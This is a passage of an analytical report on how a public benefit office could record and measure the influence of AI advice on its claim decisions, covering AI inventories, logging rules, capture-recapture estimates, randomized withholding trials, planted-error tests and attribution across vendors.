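An officer who uses a personal account over a mobile connection leaves no record in the office's systems. The office might still detect heavy use of this kind indirectly. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, cites a working paper that found associations between ChatGPT outages and measures of market trading, such as volume. The benefit office could likewise check whether officers finish fewer claims on days when a popular chatbot is down. But it decides only about 48 claims each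 working day, and that number could easily vary by about seven through chance, so a single outage would reveal only very heavy dependence. It also wouldn't show which decisions involved AI advice.

Software updates pose a different problem because they can add AI advice to a product the office has already approved, without a new contract, as happened with the scoring feature. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that vendors had introduced AI capabilities to some federal agencies that had no specific requirement for AI. US government guidance now directs agencies, where appropriate, to make vendors disclose their use of AI. The office could put a similar clause in its contracts. It could also have someone open the same test claim every month and take a screenshot of each screen. Comparing the screenshots would reveal a new score or suggestion box even if the vendor left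 it out of the update notes.

Consultants and contractors pass on AI advice in what looks like ordinary work. The checklist is now office procedure, so looking for traces of it claim by claim would be pointless. The office could instead list its rules, templates and checklists, with the author, the date and any AI involvement the author disclosed, and enter each one in the ledger as covering every claim it governs. This depends on the consultants being honest and knowing what their subcontractors did.

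AI summaries in search results are the easiest AI advice to overlook. An officer types a question about self-employed income into a search engine and reads the paragraph that appears above the links. The officer hasn't chosen to use AI and may not think of the paragraph as advice, and the network log shows only a visit to a search engine. Asking staff whether they looked up a rule online might reveal this, but asking whether they "use AI" mostly won't. The office can also run its most common queries every month and save the results, so that it at least has a record of what its officers are likely to have read.

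The ledger's definition of advice, taken literally, also covers letters that chatbots draft for claimants. It seems better to leave these out, because claimants are putting their own case and the office has to read their letters whoever wrote them.

### How existing registers have performed

Some institutions already keep lists of the AI or other technology they use, and auditors have checked a few of these lists. The largest is the US federal inventory. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies may leave out national-security uses.

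Some of the doubling may reflect older AI that agencies have only now listed, not new use. The IRS reported ten AI uses in August 2022. GAO later counted 43 more that had begun before that month but entered the agency's internal inventory only in 2023 or later. The first list therefore covered at most about a fifth of the projects then under way, although some of the gap arose because the rules on what to include changed. Work on a tool for spotting insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Rule changes can also lower a count when use has not fallen. Federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model in 2023 but dropped that requirement in 2024.

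By June 2025 the IRS inventory had grown to 126 active uses, but it still left out several contracted tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. Officials responsible for missing tools told the auditors that they knew about the agency's AI rules but hadn't realised the rules applied to contracted AI. Criminal investigators also said they might have held some uses back to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. Sixty-two of the inventory's entries had at least one quality problem, and over a quarter of all entries didn't state an expected benefit.

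Maintaining the inventory seems to have been as hard as finding the tools to list. The IRS team responsible for it lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractor support in 2025, and the agency suspended its quality reviews. The team then accepted partial entries, some with little more than a name and a contact, because it preferred them to no entry. This is the right preference for an influence ledger, because someone can complete a partial entry later but won't know to look for a tool that isn't listed.

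The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business contracting, found that the agency released its first in March 2026 and could not establish why the earlier ones were missing. Weslan Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that officials partly attributed the gap to a belief that they had no AI to report, although at least one reportable system was in use. The news site FedScoop reports that the agency had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021, and that an internal list from 2024 contained 21 uses of AI. Outsiders therefore could not infer from the missing inventories that the agency used no AI.

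European financial firms have had more practice with a stricter kind of register. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to list all their contracts with outside technology suppliers, whether or not AI is involved. The EU's three financial supervisors, the ESAs (2024), held a trial before the law took effect. Firms submitted 1,039 registers, of which 92 failed basic technical checks. The supervisors ran 116 data checks on the other 947, and only 6.5% passed every one, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. The most common fault was a missing mandatory field.

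Official reporting began in 2025. No acceptance rate for the whole EU seems to be public, but *DORA-update 7* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, gives one for the firms that AFM supervises. The European Banking Authority accepted 40% of their registers in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The rate rose even though the 2026 checks covered more data fields. CSSF's *DORA* (2026) warned firms in Luxembourg that, because of this change, a register that had passed in 2025 could fail in 2026. AFM attributes part of the rise to experience and notes that many firms hired outside help. Its system also gave firms automatic feedback and let them resubmit as often as they needed.

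A register's acceptance mainly shows that it was in the correct form. The 116 checks in the trial tested whether codes were valid, dates made sense and mandatory fields were filled in, so a register with half its suppliers missing could have passed them all. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* describes an extra review of content in 2026 to catch entries such as a company identifier of "9999999DUMMY99999999" or a supplier named "not applicable", but a check for dummy entries can't find a contract that the firm never listed. Finding omissions requires comparing the register with another source, as GAO did at the IRS when it reviewed documents and interviewed officials about tools that seemed to be missing.

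The registers were still useful. According to the Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), the supervisors used them to designate 19 technology companies as critical to European finance and bring them under direct oversight. This required finding suppliers that many firms share, and such a supplier will probably appear in the registers even if some firms forget to list it. But if the benefit office misses the scoring feature, no other office's register will make up for the omission.

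These registers all list systems or contracts, but an influence ledger needs to list decisions. The IRS inventory for June 2025 had 13 entries for voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions. Such bots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in the 2025 season. One entry per bot would not show that growth. Another entry covered a model that the agency first built to select tax returns for research audits and now also uses to select real audits in two other units. GAO thought these uses should have separate entries, but the IRS disagreed. The dispute would matter much less with a ledger of decisions, because each audit choice would have its own record.

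### Direct and proxy indicators

Financial regulators have tried to measure AI use as well as list it. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It sorted possible indicators of AI use into two kinds. Direct indicators measure the use itself, for instance an inventory of uses by activity and importance, or the share of firms that use AI for a given task. Proxy indicators, such as patent applications, job advertisements and spending on technology, are easier to obtain but only suggest that AI is in use.

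The benefit office could have both direct indicators and proxies. The number of decisions made with the summary open is a direct indicator. Licence spending, the average length of officers' notes and the time they take per claim are proxies. If one team's notes suddenly double in length while its logs show no AI use, someone should find out why. Proxies are useful for prompting such checks, but it would be a mistake to enter them in the ledger as charges.

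The Financial Stability Board reports that authorities lack an agreed definition of AI and that firms classify the same thing differently. For example, some firms that modify a supplier's model call the result a third-party model, while others call it their own. Collecting data is expensive, voluntary surveys attract an unrepresentative group of firms, and fewer than half of the responding authorities collect data at least once a year. Regulators also struggle to judge how critical an AI service is and mostly rely on the firms' own ratings. The board found no direct indicator of the risk that similar AI models push markets in the same direction. It also observes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, which would keep those models out of a register of contracts like DORA's.

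One of the board's suggestions is to track how far firms let AI make decisions without human involvement, which is fairly close to what the ledger is meant to track. But none of the board's indicators estimates how often advice changed a person's decision, which regulators would find very hard to do from outside. The office can at least count its own AI-advised decisions continuously, which no regulator in the survey could do for the firms it supervises.

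### The legal duty to keep logs

EU law will soon require some of the records that a ledger needs. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for public assistance. If the benefit office were in an EU country, it would probably have to keep the scoring feature's logs.

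The duty will not apply to systems of this type until 2 December 2027. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then the logs will not be enough for the ledger. Six months of storage is too short for an annual account, because the office could lawfully delete January's entries before it closed the year. If the logs stay on the vendor's servers, the office might not control them. The Act gives detailed requirements for a log's contents only for remote biometric identification, so a log of amber scores might comply without recording what the officer then decided. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, and the maker of the system that writes the one-page summary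 might claim this exemption. The logging rules are very unlikely to cover an officer's private chatbot. The office would do better to write its own requirements into its contracts now, including access to logs, claim numbers in every entry and storage for at least two years.

### Estimating what the records miss

Some advised decisions will be missing from all of the office's sources, however many it combines. If it has two separate lists of advised decisions, it can estimate how many are missing with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 80% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

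Suppose the office introduces its assistant team by team over a year, so that many of its 12,000 decisions involve no AI. Leave aside the consultants' checklist, which the office records separately. Logs of all kinds show 6,000 advised decisions. An anonymous staff diary records 3,000, and 2,400 of these are also in the logs. The logs therefore caught 80% of the decisions in the diary. If they caught the same share of all advised decisions, the total is

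N = (first list × second list) / overlap = 6,000 × 3,000 / 2,400 = 7,500.

The two lists together contain 6,000 + 3,000 − 2,400 = 6,600 different decisions, so an estimated 900 are on neither list. The ledger's coverage, the share of all advised decisions that it records, would be 80% from the logs alone and 88% with the diary added. The standard error from chance is only about 50 decisions, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

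The calculation assumes that an officer is equally likely to enter a decision in the diary whether or not the logs caught it. Concealment breaks this assumption. An officer who uses a private phone to keep a question out of the logs is likely to leave it out of the diary as well. Suppose officers write down 40% of their decisions with office tools but only 10% of those with private phones, and the true numbers are these:

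| | Office tools | Private phones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised decisions | 6,500 | 4,000 | 10,500 |
| In the logs | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| In the diary | 2,600 | 400 | 3,000 |
| In both | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

The office sees the same totals as before and again estimates 7,500, which is 3,000 too low. The true coverage of the two lists is 63%. In the extreme case, some officers' decisions never appear in either list, so the estimate stays the same no matter how many of those decisions there are.

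If officers recorded in the diary which device they used, the office would see much of this problem. For office tools alone, the formula gives 6,000 × 2,600 / 2,400 = 6,500, which is correct. The 400 phone entries match nothing in the logs, so the office can't apply the formula to them. It does learn that the logs miss phone use and that at least 400 decisions involved a phone. To estimate the rest, it needs a source that can detect phone use, such as a survey with the coin-flip method, rather than a third list of the same kind as the logs.

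Some errors make the estimate too high. If officers mistype claim numbers and lose a tenth of the true matches, the overlap falls to 2,160 and the estimate rises to about 8,300. The estimate is also too high if officers assume the system already records the summary and use the diary mainly for everything else.

The matching also puts the diary's anonymity at risk, because a claim number can be traced to the officer who decided the claim. Someone outside the office's management would have to do the matching and report only the totals. If officers don't trust that arrangement, they will leave out the decisions the diary is meant to reveal.

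## Measuring how far advice changed decisions

The ledger can show that the AI summary was open when an officer refused a claim, but not whether the officer would have refused it anyway. Nobody can observe that, so the office has to estimate it. It can ask officers for a judgement before they see the advice, hide the advice on randomly chosen claims, have a colleague decide the same claim without AI, or put wrong advice into test files and see who catches it. These methods differ in cost, and each tends to err in a predictable way.

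### Recording a judgement first

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, follows the order that most laboratory studies use. Participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they have read it, and make a final prediction.

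The benefit office could build the same steps into its case software. The software would hide the summary and the score until the officer had entered a decision and a confidence rating. It would then lock that entry, reveal the advice and ask for the final decision. Each claim where the two decisions differ is a reversal, so the office could count the reversals to get a gross change rate and look up the individual claims.

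The main drawback of having staff decide before they see the AI's advice is the extra time. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with AI help. Those who answered before consulting the AI took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who started with the AI. The gap could have been chance, but it widened to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 seconds each, 1,000 benefit claims would take an extra 26 hours. The real figure is probably higher, because the clinicians read only a short case description, while an officer without the AI's summary has to read the whole file. If that takes ten extra minutes per claim, 1,000 claims would take an extra 167 hours.

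A more serious problem is that people tend to keep an answer once they have given it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight gave provisional answers before they saw the AI's flags, then changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 0.7%. A ledger that counted revisions would have recorded almost no influence. But the other 11, who saw the flags from the start, agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. They also reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65%. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but the results suggest that asking for a first answer reduces the influence the office is trying to measure.

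*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect of order in an experiment with AI summaries of customer reviews. Each of the 278 participants saw four Amazon products. For each product, they read the description, then either the AI summary or four reviews, then the other. After each stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it for a friend, both on five-point scales. On average, the summary moved the product rating by 0.64 points in the direction it favoured, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

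The order of presentation mattered most. According to the fitted model, the summary moved ratings by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so milder ones might have less effect. In the benefit office, the AI summary appears when the officer opens the file, before they have read any evidence. A test that showed the summary last might therefore record less than half of its everyday effect.

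Everett and colleagues got round this problem in the clinicians' trial by using the answers that one group gave before seeing the AI's view as a baseline for everyone. Those answers scored 75%, and the same clinicians scored 82% after seeing the AI's view. Clinicians who started with the AI scored 85%. The office could likewise show officers the summary immediately on a random half of claims, ask for an initial judgement before showing it on the other half, and compare the final decisions from the one half with the initial judgements from the other. An officer's reluctance to revise an answer would then not affect the comparison. The remaining weakness is that officers may take less care over an initial judgement they know they can change.

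The AI must not see the first judgement either. In the trial, clinicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its own answers still overlapped fully with the clinicians' in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen theirs. An office that made this mistake would find its officers and AI in close agreement and record little influence, when in fact the AI had been following the officers.

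### Withholding the advice at random

The case software randomly selects some claims as they arrive and hides the summary and score on them. It still generates the advice for those claims and stores it where officers can't see it. After a few months, the office compares the two groups. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference in outcomes beyond chance is due to the advice.

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a simple trial to measure how far the Public Safety Assessment changed a judge's decisions. The assessment is a score that uses age and criminal history to predict whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the score only when the number was even.

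The number of claims the office needs depends on how small an effect it wants to detect. Let p be the approval rate and d the difference between the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

With approvals near 50% and a difference of 5 points, n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 claims per group. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 3.5 points, so if the trial measures an effect of 5 points, the true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5. The two groups together need 3,140 claims, just over three months of the office's work. If the office approves 70% of claims, about 1,320 per group is enough. Detecting small effects is impractical, because a difference of one point requires 25 times as many claims as a difference of 5, and the trial would take six and a half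 years.

The institution could withhold advice from one claim in ten instead of half. The trial would then need about 8,700 claims and take nearly nine months, but only 870 claimants would go without the advice instead of 1,570.

### Getting from the net rate to the gross rate

Suppose that in every 100 claims, the AI's advice turns 12 refusals into approvals and 7 approvals into refusals. The net change rate is 5 points and the gross change rate is 19%. If approvals rise from 50% to 55%, comparing approval rates shows only the 5-point net change. From that comparison alone, the gross rate could be as low as 5%, if every change went the same way, or as high as 95%, if the advice turned every refusal into an approval and nine in ten approvals into refusals.

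The stored advice greatly narrows this range. For example, the AI might favour approving 60 of every 100 claims and refusing the other 40.

| Per 100 claims | Approved without advice | Approved with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI favours approval (60) | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| AI favours refusal (40) | 14 | 7 | −7 |
| All claims (100) | 50 | 55 | +5 |

If the advice only ever pulls officers towards itself, the gross rate is 12 + 7 = 19%, equal to the 19-point rise in officers' agreement with the AI, from 62% to 81%. If some officers react against the advice, their reversals cancel part of that rise, so the true gross rate is higher than 19%. The difference in agreement with the AI between two random groups therefore gives a minimum for the gross rate. With 1,570 claims in each group, that difference has a margin of error of about 3 points.

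Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment illustrate the difference. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings from Dane County. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files alone and each defendant stayed in the same group for any later arrest. Their counts give these rates:

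| | Dane County, without score | Dane County, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Dane County the net change was less than half a point, but agreement rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The score therefore probably changed at least one decision in 20, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, much as they did in Stevenson and Doleac's sentencing study. In Utah the judges were much harsher than the score recommended, so it moved them mostly towards release, and the net change of 5.3 points is close to the rise in agreement. The same product had a similar minimum gross effect in both places but very different net effects, so the office can't assume that another agency's result applies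 to its own officers.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a related calculation to reanalyse ten datasets on AI advice, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In some of the datasets, one group had advice and another didn't, so the data couldn't show whether any individual changed their mind. The share of unadvised people who disagreed with the AI is the most that advice could convert. For each case, the calculation divides the difference between the two groups' disagreement rates by that share. If 40% of unadvised people disagree with the AI and 30% of advised people do, the advice has converted 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%.

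Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The method overestimates acceptance when few people judge each case, because the researchers counted acceptance as zero wherever the advised group had moved away from the AI. Some of those moves are due to chance, and setting them to zero while keeping chance moves toward the AI raises the average. The method also needs many people to decide the same case, but the office decides each claim once, so it would have to pool similar claims. In the table above, unadvised officers disagree with the AI on 24 of the 60 claims where it favours approval, and advised officers disagree on 12, so acceptance is 50%.

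### When the unadvised group has advice

Officers can still ask a personal chatbot when the summary is hidden. If they do so on a fifth of the unadvised claims, and the chatbot has the same effect as the office's own tools, the comparison captures only 80% of the effect. A measured 5 points then implies a true effect of 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 points. This chatbot use also makes the trial longer. If the true effect is 5 points, the groups will differ by only 4, and each will need about 2,450 claims instead of 1,570.

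The opposite problem occurs when officers have the advice available and don't open it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, had both problems in a Colorado trial of 4,681 children. Teams of child-protection workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and 80 children in the control group had a score available because their families had changed. Having the score available reduced an index of harm, built from hospital records, by 0.05 standard deviations. Grimon and Mills estimated a reduction of 0.07 standard deviations in the cases where teams used the score.

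The general correction divides the measured effect by the difference between the two groups in the share of claims decided with advice. If officers open the summary on 73% of the claims that show it and use a chatbot on 20% of those that don't, a measured effect of 5 percentage points becomes 5 / 0.53, or about 9.4 points per advised decision. The office has to estimate the 20%, because that use is hidden. If the true figure is 40%, the effect is about 15 points, so a poor estimate of exposure can cause a larger error than a small sample.

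Officers who see the summary on only some claims may also behave differently from officers who always see it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who likes to treat all cases alike and therefore ignores a score that appears too seldom. If the judge follows the score only when it accompanies more than 60% of cases, a trial that shows it on half of them will find no effect, even though showing it on every case would affect the judge's decisions. In their other models, judges respond less as the number of high-risk warnings grows, or as they see the score make mistakes. Officers might also learn from the summaries what to look for and apply it to claims without one, which would shrink the measured difference too.

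These are models, and the Colorado trial offers some reassurance. Grimon and Mills compared days when many families had scores with days when few did. They found no sign that the number of families with scores affected those without, although their estimates were imprecise. The office could run a similar check by hiding the summary on half of one team's claims and a tenth of another's. It could also borrow the design of *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which some participants get no AI advice during six early tasks and researchers then compare how readily all participants accept it in two later ones.

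Giving the summary to some officers and not others would prevent the mixing but create a worse problem, because chance differences between the two groups of officers could hide the summary's effect. If each officer decides 400 claims a year, the office has about 30 officers. Suppose their approval rates typically differ from the average by 7 percentage points. With 15 officers in each group, the trial couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7 points, no matter how many claims they decided. A better compromise is for each officer to work some weeks with the summary and some without, in random order.

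### When withholding is wrong

In the Colorado trial, showing teams the score did not change the total number of investigations but shifted them towards children at greater risk. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect on the wider index of harm met it. Some children in the control group probably came to harm that the score would have helped to prevent. The trial was still defensible, because nobody knew beforehand that the score would help, and critics had warned that such scores might do damage. After the trial, the agency made the score available for every family.

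The benefit office can apply the same test. Withholding the advice is acceptable while there is real doubt about whether it helps. If the office already has good evidence that the summary catches overlooked disability premiums, withholding it from randomly chosen claims just to update the ledger means knowingly underpaying some claimants. Claims from people who face eviction should stay out of the trial in any case, because a correction may come too late.

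Withholding the AI product may also be unlawful. If the law requires an officer to consider certain information and the officer receives it through the AI product, the office can't withhold that product. An officer with impaired sight may have a legal right to keep the summary as a workplace adjustment. In some countries, rules on equal treatment may limit how far a public body can vary its procedure by lottery. The office should get legal advice on these points before the trial.

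The office can avoid most of the difficulty by hiding the advice only until the officer has recorded a first judgement, then revealing it before the letter goes out. The claimant loses only a few minutes. If the advice must stay hidden longer, the office could have someone recheck every refusal in the withheld group with the summary open. With 1,570 claims in that group and half of them refused, that means about 785 rechecks.

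### A second officer without AI

The office can instead leave live decisions unchanged and have a second officer decide a sample of finished claims again with every AI tool switched off. The first officer still decides every claim with the AI's advice, and the summary stays at the front of the file as usual. The second officer must not see the first decision, the AI's output, or any notes that might contain its wording.

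Officers disagree with each other even without AI. Experts who had earlier labelled the dogs' X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used agreed only weakly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If officers agreed at the same level and approved about half of claims, two of them would disagree on 28% of claims. The office should do better, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult images, but a raw count of mismatches would still include a lot of ordinary human disagreement.

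A third officer can measure that disagreement. Suppose two officers without AI disagree on 20% of claims, and the original, advised decision differs from an unadvised one on 31.4%. If advice is equally likely to change a decision whether or not the officers would have agreed on it, the gross change rate is

(31.4% − 20%) / (1 − 2 × 20%) = 19%.

That assumption is doubtful, and it makes the estimate too low. Advice probably changes decisions most often on borderline claims, where officers already disagree. If officers would approve a claim half the time, the second officer will disagree with the first half the time whatever the first decided, so a reversal caused by advice adds nothing to the mismatch.

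The procedure also takes a lot of staff time for an imprecise estimate. If 400 claims each go to two extra officers and a decision takes half an hour, it takes 400 hours, and the margin of error on the 19% is still roughly 10 points. Reopening a finished file also can't reveal influence on what went into it. In the cleaner's case, the second officer would find the bank statement still missing and no record of a phone call, and might well refuse the claim too.

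Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking the tie when they disagree. Pooled across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the method by pairing judgements that people had already made, so it has not yet been shown to work in a real office. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, which would be 2,400 to 5,900 of the office's claims each year. For every claim, the office would have a judgement that a person made without the AI's advice, which would improve its measurements as well as its decisions.

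### Planting wrong advice

The remaining procedure tests whether officers notice bad advice. The office takes closed claims whose correct outcome is clear and prepares each in three versions. One has an accurate summary, one has no summary, and one has a summary with a single important error, such as listing a bank statement as missing when it is in the file. Each officer sees only one version of any claim. The office records the decision, whether the officer reported the error, and whether they opened the original document or asked for more evidence. It must never use live claims for this test, since a missed error would cost a real person money.

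The test needs the version without a summary because officers make mistakes on their own. If they decide 10% of claims wrongly without a summary and 35% with the faulty one, the wrong advice accounts for 25 percentage points. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found, in an experiment with 831 people, that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the share of "don't know" answers by about 16. Higher stakes did not detectably reduce either effect. Officers with fewer doubts will probably ask for less evidence, so the test should count requests for evidence as well as wrong decisions.

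If each of 30 officers handles ten test files at 20 minutes each, the exercise takes 100 hours, plus the time to write the errors. The results can easily overstate how well officers catch errors in ordinary work. Officers who know a file is a test will check it more carefully, and they may stay alert because the test contains far more errors than usual. Small tests are also weak evidence of safety. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 10%. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the office planted. The ledger should list this result separately from the charges because it measures dependence.

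### Warnings, labels and officers' own impressions

The product-summary experiment gives a reason not to rely on officers' own reports of whether the summary influenced them, though asking them would be much easier. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the sources by how helpful they had been. The AI summary had moved people more than the reviews did in about 28% of observations, but they ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6%. Participants tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, but when they were wrong, they mostly ranked the summary too low. An office that relied on such answers would therefore understate the influence of its AI.

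Surveys of trust don't measure how far advice changed decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, correct or intelligent. Raees and Papangelis also warn that trust measures don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

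A label such as "AI-generated, please check" may have little effect for similar reasons. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label but relied on it just as much. They also cite evidence that personalised messages can remain more persuasive than generic ones after people learn that AI has tailored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that warnings meant to increase scepticism will often fail, because their participants were already sceptical and the summaries still influenced them. Neither experiment tested a warning label directly, and a label that makes officers open the original document might work better than one that only gives the text's source. The office can test its label by showing it on a random half of claims and comparing how often officers agree with the AI with and without it. Until then, it shouldn't reduce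 any charge on the grounds that a label was shown.

### A baseline that wears out

Recording first judgements, withholding advice and using a second officer all rely on a comparison with decisions people make without AI. As officers pick up the AI's habits, some of its influence carries over into those decisions too, and the comparison misses that part.

Suppose officers approved 50% of claims before they had the AI and 55% after. Three years later, they still approve 55% with the AI but now approve 54% without it. The net effect in a new trial would be 1 percentage point. The difference from the original baseline would still be 5 points, but 4 of those would now come from habits that persist when the AI is off.

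Loss of practice has the opposite effect on the measurement. Say officers used to spot an overlooked disability premium in eight files out of ten when working alone, and in nine with the assistant. If their unaided rate falls to six while the assisted rate stays at nine, the assistant's measured contribution triples, from one file in ten to three, although the assistant hasn't improved. Berger and colleagues discuss this risk and cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), an observational study by Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors. Both processes can happen in the same office at once, so a steady result from year to year might only mean that they have cancelled out.

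New recruits offer a partial check, but they lack experience, and most will have used a chatbot. The office's archive is more useful because it holds thousands of claims decided before the office adopted the AI, which can serve as a baseline even if nobody planned one. Each year the office could remove the outcomes from a few hundred of those files and have current officers decide them without AI, under the rules that applied at the time. If officers originally approved half of the files and now approve 54%, the way they judge claims has changed. The AI is one possible cause, along with new managers, new training and staff turnover. To separate these causes, the office can compare teams that have used the AI for different lengths of time, if it recorded when each team started.

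## Adding up influence across vendors

The office can't find its total by measuring each product separately and adding the results. In the cleaner's case, the officer might well have phoned for the bank statement if any one of the four AI outputs had been missing. Four trials that each withheld a different output would then each count the refusal as reversed, and the ledger would show four changed decisions instead of one. Adding separate results can also undercount. If the summary and the score both warn about the same missing document, and either warning is enough to cause a refusal, withholding only one changes nothing, so both accounts show zero.

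One product can also change the effect of another. Suppose the office tests four arrangements on similar claims, and advice changes decisions only from approval to refusal.

| Advice available | Refusals per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Summary only | 32 |
| Chatbot only | 30 |
| Summary and chatbot | 40 |

The chatbot has no effect by itself, but it adds eight refusals when officers read the summary first, because the summary changes what they ask it. An officer who starts from the file asks what evidence a self-employed claimant needs. After reading in the summary that a bank statement is missing, the officer instead asks whether the rules allow a refusal without one, and the chatbot may answer both questions correctly.

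Together, the two products cause 10 extra refusals per 100 claims. If each vendor tests its product alone, the effects are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. If the office withholds each product in turn while the other stays on, the effects are 10 and 8, which add up to 18.

The figures do add up if the office introduces the products one at a time and measures each step from where the last one ended. If the summary comes first, it adds 2 and the chatbot adds 8. If the chatbot comes first, it adds 0 and the summary adds 10. The total is always 10, but each vendor's share depends on the order. Averaging over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, assigns 6 to the summary and 4 to the chatbot. This is a fair way to divide the total, but it requires a result for every combination of products, and four products have 16 combinations.

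### Two ways that separate privacy budgets fail

Browsers that keep a separate privacy budget for each company have a similar problem. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat and colleagues model several companies that query the same data, each with its own budget of ε. Each company chooses its questions using only its own earlier results, which rules out deliberate collusion. The paper proves that a company can still learn more than its budget allows.

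The first theorem covers data that changes over time. The proof starts with a dataset that either contains one particular person's record or is empty. Each of n companies uses up its budget on a noisy count of the records, and the result is more likely to exceed one half if the person's record is there. One new record then enters the dataset for each result above one half. A last company, which has not yet used its budget, then takes a noisy count of all the records. At ε = 1 and n = 100, it will find about 30 new records if the person was absent and about 70 if the person was present, and the noise in its count is far too small to hide the difference.

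The last company's privacy loss is at least

ε + nε′,

where ε′ is a positive number that depends on ε. At ε = 1, the formula in the proof gives ε′ ≈ 0.37. With ten other companies, the loss is therefore at least 4.7, although the budget allows 1. The last company never saw the others' results. It learned from them indirectly, because they had shaped the data. Tholoniat and colleagues give the example of a news site that shows an ad for either shoes or hats, depending on bids that both advertisers base on earlier measurements. The ad then becomes part of the data that other companies query. The team's earlier proof for Cookie Monster had assumed a fixed dataset and so missed this.

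In the second theorem, the data stays fixed, but the companies share an overall cap in addition to their own budgets. Each of n companies spends part of its budget on a first question and asks a follow-up that uses much more only if the answer is high. The cap therefore runs out more often when the true value is high. A newcomer whose query is refused learns something from the refusal that its own budget doesn't account for. At ε = 1, the excess again grows in proportion to n once there are about 18 other companies. Hiding the refusals, as Cookie Monster does, doesn't prevent the leak, because the missing data still changes the totals that the newcomer receives.

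Both proofs construct a worst case, so they establish that the guarantee can fail without showing how much an ordinary advertiser would learn.

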